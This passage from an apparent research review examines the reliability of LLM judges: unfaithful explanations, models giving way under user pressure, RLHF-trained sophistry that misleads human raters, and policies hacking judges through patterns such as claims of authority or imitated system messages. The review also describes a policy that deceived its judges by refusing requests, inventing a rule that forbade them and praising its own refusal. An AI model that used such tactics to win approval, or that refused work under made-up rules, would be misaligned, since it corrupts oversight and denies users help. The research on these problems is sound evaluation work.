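*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested more directly whether explanations follow the evidence. Most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, both by the same LLM, so neither was really better. Five small open models judged the pairs without labels, with true labels, with false labels that presented one summary as the work of an older extraction program, and with meaningless badges. The researchers then compared explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same.

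The explanations changed a lot even when the verdict did not. The reported difference was about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. By the study's formula, that would mean a text-comparison model rated the two explanations as nearly opposite in meaning, which is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries. The figure looks more like another measure the researchers defined, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. New wording alone doesn't prove that the label supplied the reasons, because almost any change to a prompt changes the wording of the reply.

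In another, more informative test, the researchers had the judges give a verdict under false labels, then revealed the true ones. Under the ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. Each judge had given reasons for its first verdict, but those reasons evidently did little to prevent the change.

The researchers compared this with a procedure in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, then scores the summaries from those notes alone and gives its verdict last. Judges using this procedure changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. They also called more ties, which are correct for paraphrases, but ties alone don't explain the improvement. With a simpler prompt that only listed the criteria, the judges also called many ties but still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

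It is less clear which way the labels shifted the verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, true labels produced shifts entirely towards the favoured side, while false labels produced almost no shifts towards that side. A judge that follows labels should shift in both cases, so some of these judges may have reacted to the presence of labels rather than their content. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

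A judge's written reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused its verdict. Swapping the dates on the ELI5 explanations changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts, yet none of its reasons mentioned a date. An auditor can find out whether a cue matters by changing it and asking the judge again.

The reasons can still help when they are specific enough to check. If a judge writes that the third line of a proof divides by zero, you can check whether it does, whatever caused the verdict. You can't check a comment that an answer is "clear and complete" in the same way.

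### Giving way in conversation

The cues so far all appear before the judge gives a verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) examined pressure applied afterwards. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. For each model, the researchers picked questions on which another model had given a different answer. The model being tested was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

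They then presented the disagreement in two ways. In the conversation condition, the user replied with the other model's complete reasoning and asked the first model for a final choice. In the judging condition, the model saw the question and both answers in one new prompt and had to pick the more accurate answer. The opposing argument was the same in both.

Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often in conversation than as a judge, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80% of its right answers in conversation and 43% as a judge. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 24% and 13%.

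GPT-4o-mini was the exception, abandoning 27% in conversation and 36% as a judge. Position bias may be the reason if the opposing answer always came second in the judging prompt, as the description of the method suggests. BayesJudge found that this model leans towards the second of two summaries.

Kim and Khashabi also varied how the user objected. The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column shows how many final answers would be right if exactly half were right at the start.

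| How the opposing answer appears | Model adopts it | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% | 62% |
| In conversation, with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 61% |
| In conversation, answer only, neutral wording | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 58% |
| In conversation, answer only, casual and assertive | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 59% |

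Neutrally worded objections were more persuasive when they included more reasoning, even when the reasoning was wrong. But a casual, assertive message with no reasoning was by far the most persuasive. Tone may not be the only cause, since the neutral message asked the model to weigh the new answer against its own analysis, while the assertive one just told it what the answer should be.

Models that gave way more often also corrected more of their mistakes, so final accuracy differed by only a few points. Conversation mainly made the models adopt the opposing answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

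Kim and Khashabi show that the framing matters, but they don't isolate which part of it has the effect. The opposing argument is the same in both conditions, so it can't be the cause. Nor can a preference for work that the model knows to be its own. In conversation the first answer is plainly the model's own, so the effect that Chae and colleagues found should make the model defend it. Most likely, models learn from example conversations to accept corrections from users, and this outweighs any preference for their own work.

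The models in this experiment were answering multiple-choice questions, not grading, but the result matters for anyone who lets a student or developer dispute an LLM judge's verdict. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting both positions as an evaluation task in a new session. The models kept 69% of their right answers that way, compared with 55% when a user made the same argument in conversation and 24% when a user casually asserted a different answer.

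## Can plausible but wrong reasoning win approval?

*Sophistry* is reasoning that is convincing but wrong, whether or not the writer intends to mislead. A faulty proof can mislead an examiner even if the student made an honest mistake. Lying, by contrast, means stating something you believe to be false. A language model may produce a bad argument without internally representing it as bad. It can also mislead with true sentences, for example by quoting only the lines of a story that support its answer.

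A judge can't ignore reasoning the way it could in principle ignore a label, a heading or a confident tone, because reasoning is what it has to evaluate. It has to find any flaw in it, which takes knowledge and time.

### Planted errors

The simplest test is to plant an error in a sound answer and see whether the judge reacts. Chen and colleagues tested both people and LLMs this way in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). According to the summary in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), misinformation and cues of authority could sway both. *Justice or Prejudice?* credits Chen and colleagues, among others, with identifying *fallacy oversight*, a judge's failure to notice a logical error.

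Newer LLM judges detect most planted fallacies. The test set released with *Justice or Prejudice?* adds flawed reasoning to the better of two answers, which should change the judge's verdict. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), an Anthropic Haiku model detected the fallacy 97% of the time and an Opus model 93%.

Factual errors seem to be harder to spot than bad logic. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) planted factual errors in Korean answers that people had rated highly. The researchers threw out 34 cases in which their reviewers could not identify the error, which made the test easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored only 69% and GPT-4o 67% when comparing pairs of nearly identical answers, where guessing would give 50%. These are old models, and their knowledge of Korea may have been weak. But a judge can often find a fallacy just by reading the text, whereas to check a fact it has to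 know the answer or look it up.

Errors that people make naturally are also harder for judges to catch than planted fallacies. *RealMath-Eval* had recent LLM judges grade students' maths solutions, and at least 26% of every judge's grades were severe misjudgments. The researchers sorted 64 failures by cause. In one group of 26, the judge often gave partial credit for logic that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps, such as a missing condition.

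People also fill gaps in the answers they judge. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes human evaluators who mentally repaired fluent, well-structured answers as they read, smoothing over contradictions and treating speculation as reasonable elaboration. Once an answer seemed on topic, they were less likely to check its details.

How closely people read also depends on who they think wrote the text. Nahar and colleagues had 505 people rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Different groups saw the same comments under different labels. Three LLMs also rated the comments.

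| Rater | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is an average over all the human groups, whose ratings of sound comments were similar. The "written by human" label raised the rating of a flawed comment by almost a point. People who saw this label or the "human with AI assistance" label also finished about three minutes sooner, so they probably read less critically. They were about as confident when rating flawed comments as when rating sound ones.

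Nahar and colleagues conclude that the LLMs were generally stricter than people and largely immune to the labels. But a strict rater can still be poor at telling good reasoning from bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated everything low, and people who saw no label separated the two kinds of comment more widely than any of the three LLMs did.

### Training on approval

Training might tailor a model's errors to the evaluator, because the model earns more reward when the evaluator approves its wrong answers. Planted errors are not tailored in this way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sophistry emerges even when developers don't intend it. Earlier studies had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by instructing them to deceive or training them on bad examples.

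They distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness is what the developer wants, as measured by gold labels.
- Human approval is the verdict of people who have limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap, automatic stand-in for human approval, and it is the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

Training a policy can raise both its reward and human approval of its answers without making the answers more correct. This is more worrying than a policy that exploits the reward without fooling anyone, for example by writing gibberish that happens to score well but that a person would reject at once.

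The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit provided the gold labels. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

For QuALITY, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B against two reward models in separate runs. The *general* one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The *task-specific* one had learned from human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). For APPS, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B without a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program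 passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could see the passage, and the students could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after training.

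| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On QuALITY, which offered two options, the model must therefore have chosen the same wrong option both times. Only its argument changed, and many more people accepted the error after reading the new one.

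With the task-specific reward, the evaluators also became worse at recognising correct answers. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the figures for approval and wrong verdicts imply about 11 more wrong approvals and about 5 more wrong rejections per 100 answers, counting "not sure" as a rejection. After training, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain these results. Reduced effort doesn't explain them either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the programming result comes from only ten students and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

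As a control, Wen and colleagues trained both models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, while approval and the false positive rate rose much less than with the proxy rewards, or fell. So whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends on the reward.

### How the trained models misled people

The evaluators' explanations of their verdicts give some idea of what training changed. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented before training was often irrelevant or nonsensical. When asked about open-access publishing, the trained model supported its wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. In other answers, the trained model quoted real passages from the text that seemed to support the wrong option, so even an evaluator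 who looked up the quotation could be misled.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its faulty causal claims were subtler too.

On APPS, the model's wrong programs got better after training at passing the tests that people write. One passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students found them harder to read and relied more on testing.

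Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that works on a model's internal activity instead of its output. A similar probe had ranked a flawed program above a sound one 99.3% of the time on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained with RLHF, the best probe did little better than guessing.

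One possible reason is that the sleeper agent represents its flawed code as a distinct kind of behaviour, while the other model just writes programs that tend to pass easy tests. That would fit the distinction between sophistry and lying. But the fact that one type of probe failed doesn't show that there was nothing to detect.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference.

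On QuALITY, neither reward model saw the story. Each saw only the question, the two options and the argument it was scoring, so it couldn't check the argument against the text and could reward one that only sounded right. The policy saw little of the story either, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that they lacked enough information to settle 86% to 88% of the questions.

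If a policy usually can't find the correct answer and its reward can't verify the answer, training can improve little except the policy's argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the setup with the general reward. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original model had stayed at around 50%. (A training curve in their appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70%.)

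To separate the causes, they kept the new model and the reasoning but withheld the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly matters for learning to answer correctly. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. Their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this result means the new base model or the reasoning step must have played a part.

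Chandna and colleagues' definition of sophistry is also narrower than the question Wen and colleagues asked, because sophistry doesn't require accuracy to fall. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the policy may still be learning to convince people. Only human evaluators could tell, and Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They also reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors.

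Wen and colleagues replied that both restrictions were realistic. They said that real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long article, so the reward model wasn't given the article, and that the judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the full story either. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper mentions neither restriction.

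The reply is more convincing about cost than about the reward model. A rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, and the study's evaluators had the passage. The reward model had no passage to search, so it was a weaker judge than the human raters it replaced.

In the control run, however, training on true correctness did improve correctness, which should have been difficult if, as the critics argue, the policy almost never had the information it needed. Perhaps that run used longer passages, or perhaps a shortened passage often makes one option more likely without settling the question unambiguously, which was the strict standard GPT-4o had to apply.

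### What the dispute leaves standing

The human verdicts still count as evidence, because people who had the passage in front of them accepted the same wrong options far more often after the policy was trained. So a policy trained with a judge that can't check the facts can learn arguments that also mislead people who can check at least some of those facts.

The QuALITY results don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer would normally give the policy and the reward model the text they need. They also don't show how large the effect would be in a better setup. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than annotators.

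The programming result is stronger, although it has a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that the students found hard to read. But the rest of the descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program. The result is also easy to explain, because the policy trained on easy tests, people checked its programs with easy tests, and wrong programs that pass one set will often pass the other. Nobody has rerun this experiment without the length limits.

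Giving the policy the information it needs might reduce the number of errors evaluators accept, even if each error became more convincing. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong. At the 46.7% false positive rate measured before training with the general reward, evaluators would accept about 23 of them. If training raises that rate to 70.2% and accuracy stays the same, they would accept about 35. If accuracy also rises to 72%, they would accept about 20. This last case is hypothetical because nobody has measured the false positive rate when the policy has the information it needs.

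### Persuasion and accepted errors

Other experiments measure how well AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

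The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate study, professional fundraisers persuaded people to give about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised an extra 21 pence.

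Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups in the first two studies, the average number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could barely tell when a partner was inaccurate. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's impression that the partner had lied or made things up.

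This last result suggests that readers don't filter out false claims when there are many of them, which matters for human raters. The main results, however, measure changes in opinion rather than a false positive rate. A policy proposal has no gold label, so someone who moves from 40 to 55 hasn't necessarily accepted an error. An AI could score well on persuasion by convincing people of true claims and still have a low false positive rate. The participants were also giving their own opinions, whereas a rater has to check whether an answer is right.

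When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't help with training, because a rater's verdict goes into the data when they give it, before the effect can fade.

Preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with an earlier version trained only on conspiracy texts. Preference training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments then added just 0.03. But this training used fixed pairs rather than reinforcement learning, so we can infer little from this about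 the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Testing whether persuasion leads people to accept errors requires questions with known answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 such questions, mostly about physics and probability. Each participant answered all of them, discussed five with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each, and could then change those answers. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

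When participants never learned the correct answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. The questions were deliberately hard (students in a pilot study got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing), so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Raters who evaluate answers they couldn't have produced themselves are in a similar position, and they usually don't find out afterwards whether they were right.

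## What happens when a model is trained against an LLM judge?

Wen and colleagues took the reward in their experiments from a reward model or from two easy tests. An LLM judge that supplies the reward may grade tens of thousands of answers during training, so the policy has many chances to find wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier method, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same question instead. A training step works like this:

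1. The policy writes a group of answers to a question, usually eight in these experiments.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how much a single step can change, and some versions also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point.

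With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantages work out as follows:

| Answers the judge accepts | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

Suppose a question is too hard for the policy and all eight answers are wrong. If the judge mistakenly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. On an easy question, where the judge accepts a wrong answer along with six correct ones, the wrong answer gets only 0.35, a seventh as much. The large advantage on hard questions is useful when the judge is right, because a rare correct answer gets it too.

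### More acceptance without more accuracy

Wang (2026) measured judge hacking in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. The study trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B), on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Eight open models with 0.6B to 8B parameters served as judges, in 12 combinations of judge and trained model. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's answer.

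Wang then tested the policies on 200 other problems with known answers. The table compares the results before training and after 150 steps. In the last two rows, the reward came from known answers instead of a judge.

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
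| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Known answers | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Known answers | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy rose by at most 3.7 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations, even at its peak during training. A difference of that size could be chance with only 200 problems.

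The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on a larger test of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) when the known answers were used as the reward, so the judges are probably why it didn't improve in the other runs. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have been unable to learn much in 150 steps from any reward. But the judges seem responsible for its collapse to 9% and 2%, since it stayed at 32% with the known answers.

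Someone who watched only the answers written during training could have missed the problem, because those answers became more accurate at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. The policy chose its tokens partly at random during training, but in the test it always chose the most probable next token. With the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's sampled answers became 23 points more accurate in 50 steps, but its test answers improved by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently.

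The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary solutions with a mistake in them. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly found that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge still gave the solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, 127 followed a wrong plan and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. The judges had to reply with one word, so they could not write out the arithmetic before deciding.

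### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy?

Some judges accepted far fewer wrong answers than others as training went on. Qwen2.5 7B accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and 47% in steps 101 to 150. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, that share rose from 45% to 99%.

One explanation is that better judges accept fewer wrong answers. Another is that the outcome depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take the second view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If they are right, a judge that works well with one policy may fail with a stronger one, even on the same task.

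Wang measured a judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one. He measured the depth of judge hacking as the rise in the false positive rate divided by the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 26.5% to 86% is a depth of 81%, since the rate could have risen to 100%. Across the 12 combinations, depth correlated at −0.69 with judge quality (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34).

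Two of the combinations also contradict the gap explanation. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, so the 3B judge should have been harder to hack. Instead, hacking began about 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge, and the depth of hacking was 82%, compared with 41% for the 7B judge.

The results favour judge quality, but 12 combinations are too few to settle the question. The interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero, and it is probably too narrow because many of the combinations share a judge or a policy. Wang defines the gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both as log-odds, so for any one policy, the gap and judge quality rank the judges in the same order. Only a comparison between policies can separate the two explanations, and the study had just two policies, both weak.

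The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many of the problems as the policy could. When Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, their policy hacked it faster. But this made the judge both worse and further behind the policy, so the result doesn't show which of the two explains the hacking either.

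A judge's size does not reliably predict how well it resists hacking. When the same 0.5B policy was trained against judges of 7B to 8B parameters, the depth of hacking was 37% for Qwen2.5, 67% for Llama 3.1 and 85% for OLMo 2.

### Which weakness does a policy exploit first?

A judge can have many weaknesses, and a policy can only earn reward from those it happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this idea in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of answer that LLM judges sometimes accept even though they contain no real solution, such as a bare claim to be correct. Their judges could see the correct answer, unlike Wang's.

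They define a pattern's *exposure* as how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step in their experiment uses 256 answers, so multiplying exposure by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern per step.

Here are two of their runs, both with the same small judge. Each starts from a policy that produces two of the patterns:

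| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| 1 | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 2 | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 2 | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

For the first row, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. Neither the judge's false positive rate nor frequency alone predicts what the policy exploited first in both runs. In run 1, the claim that a proof exists had the highest false positive rate, but the policy first exploited the claim of authority. In run 2, the imitation of a system message was most frequent, but the policy first exploited the claim that a proof exists. The judge accepted that claim 90% of the time in both runs, but the policy produced it more often from the start in run 2.

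The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in six of these runs and the highest frequency in two.

However, Lyu and colleagues had taught the policy these patterns. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too few for training to pick up, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples in which about a quarter of the answers were such patterns, or 3% to 3.8% in the runs with two patterns. Three control runs without the seeded patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. So exposure predicts which of the known patterns prevails once the policy produces them, but the experiment doesn't show that a policy would start producing them without seeding. The 12 runs also started from only three fine-tuned policies,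 so they are not 12 independent tests.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, as the arithmetic of GRPO would suggest. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. To spread, a pattern also has to do better than the average answer. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than average on hard problems, but no better on easy ones.

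The same logic explains why exposure predicts only the first pattern the policy exploits. Once most answers contain the claim of authority, average acceptance approaches 61%, and the pattern with 90% acceptance has the advantage. When the researchers repeated run 1 with another random seed, the claim that a proof exists took off 20 steps after the claim of authority and later replaced it. Blocking the dominant pattern doesn't necessarily help. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the previously dominant pattern, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than the first time.

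Exposure may also explain why Wang's policies needed no seeding. At the start of training, about 76% of the 0.5B policy's answers were wrong, and the 3B judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers. With 64 answers per step, the judge accepted roughly 13 wrong answers each step. These answers don't share one obvious pattern, so they are harder to block with a rule.

### Judges that reason before scoring

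A judge that can reason before it gives a score should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* on general requests with no answer key. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. They used its scores from 0 to 9 to train smaller Qwen3 judges and to evaluate the policies trained against those judges.

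Judges without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7B to 14B. Most policies trained with them eventually got the top score from their training judge, while their score from gpt-oss-120b ended up falling. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving their score from gpt-oss-120b.

An ordinary test of the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this difference. In such a test, the 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

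But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the best policy, an 8B Llama model, they found that it was deceiving the judges. It refused the user's request, invented a rule that forbade the request, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's prompt several times to target the trick, but the trick still worked on that model.

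The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39.1%. Policies built on two other models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

The small reasoning judges were trained on reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers skipped this training, the policies no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b and showed the usual signs of hacking. The small judges probably picked up some of the large model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that fooled one could fool the other. High scores from a second, stronger LLM are therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved; in this case, people found the problem by reading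 the answers.

### Which of a judge's errors does the policy inherit?

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined which of a judge's errors affect a trained model's answers to new questions. They trained two models, with 7B and 8B parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the answer had a better than even chance of being accepted.

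Wrong answers that the judge accepted during training had little effect on how the policy answered new questions. To test this, the researchers built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After the policy was trained against it, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised individual answers. It accepted only 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

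The judge's rejections of correct answers did more damage when those answers were to the same kind of question. At its normal setting, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many answers that the models trained against it never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers raised its threshold until it accepted only 35% of the answers. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training set about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. After training, on new questions about former states, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known before.

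To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the same 12 answers. With none of the 12 rejected, Llama refused 31% of the new questions about former capitals that it could answer before training. It refused 85% with four rejected and 97% with all 12 rejected.

When the researchers prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it could still name 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, because a model trained with equally strict random rejections refused to answer about as often. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

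The form of an answer also carried over to new questions, which got longer answers in all eight runs where the grader rewarded length. This may explain why judge hacking spread to new problems in Wang's experiment but mostly didn't here, because a maths solution has a form that can look convincing on any problem, whereas a trivia answer is only a few words long.

A grader's access to correct answers carried over to new questions no better than its wrong acceptances did. Training with the answer key, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than training without any outside knowledge. In the training without outside knowledge, the policy was rewarded for giving the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on, or for saying "I don't know" when they disagreed. This method nearly matched the answer key on average, but it did clearly worse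 in one of six settings, where the policy was often confident and wrong. It suits teaching a policy when to abstain, but may not help it learn to solve new problems.

### Do the results apply to larger models?

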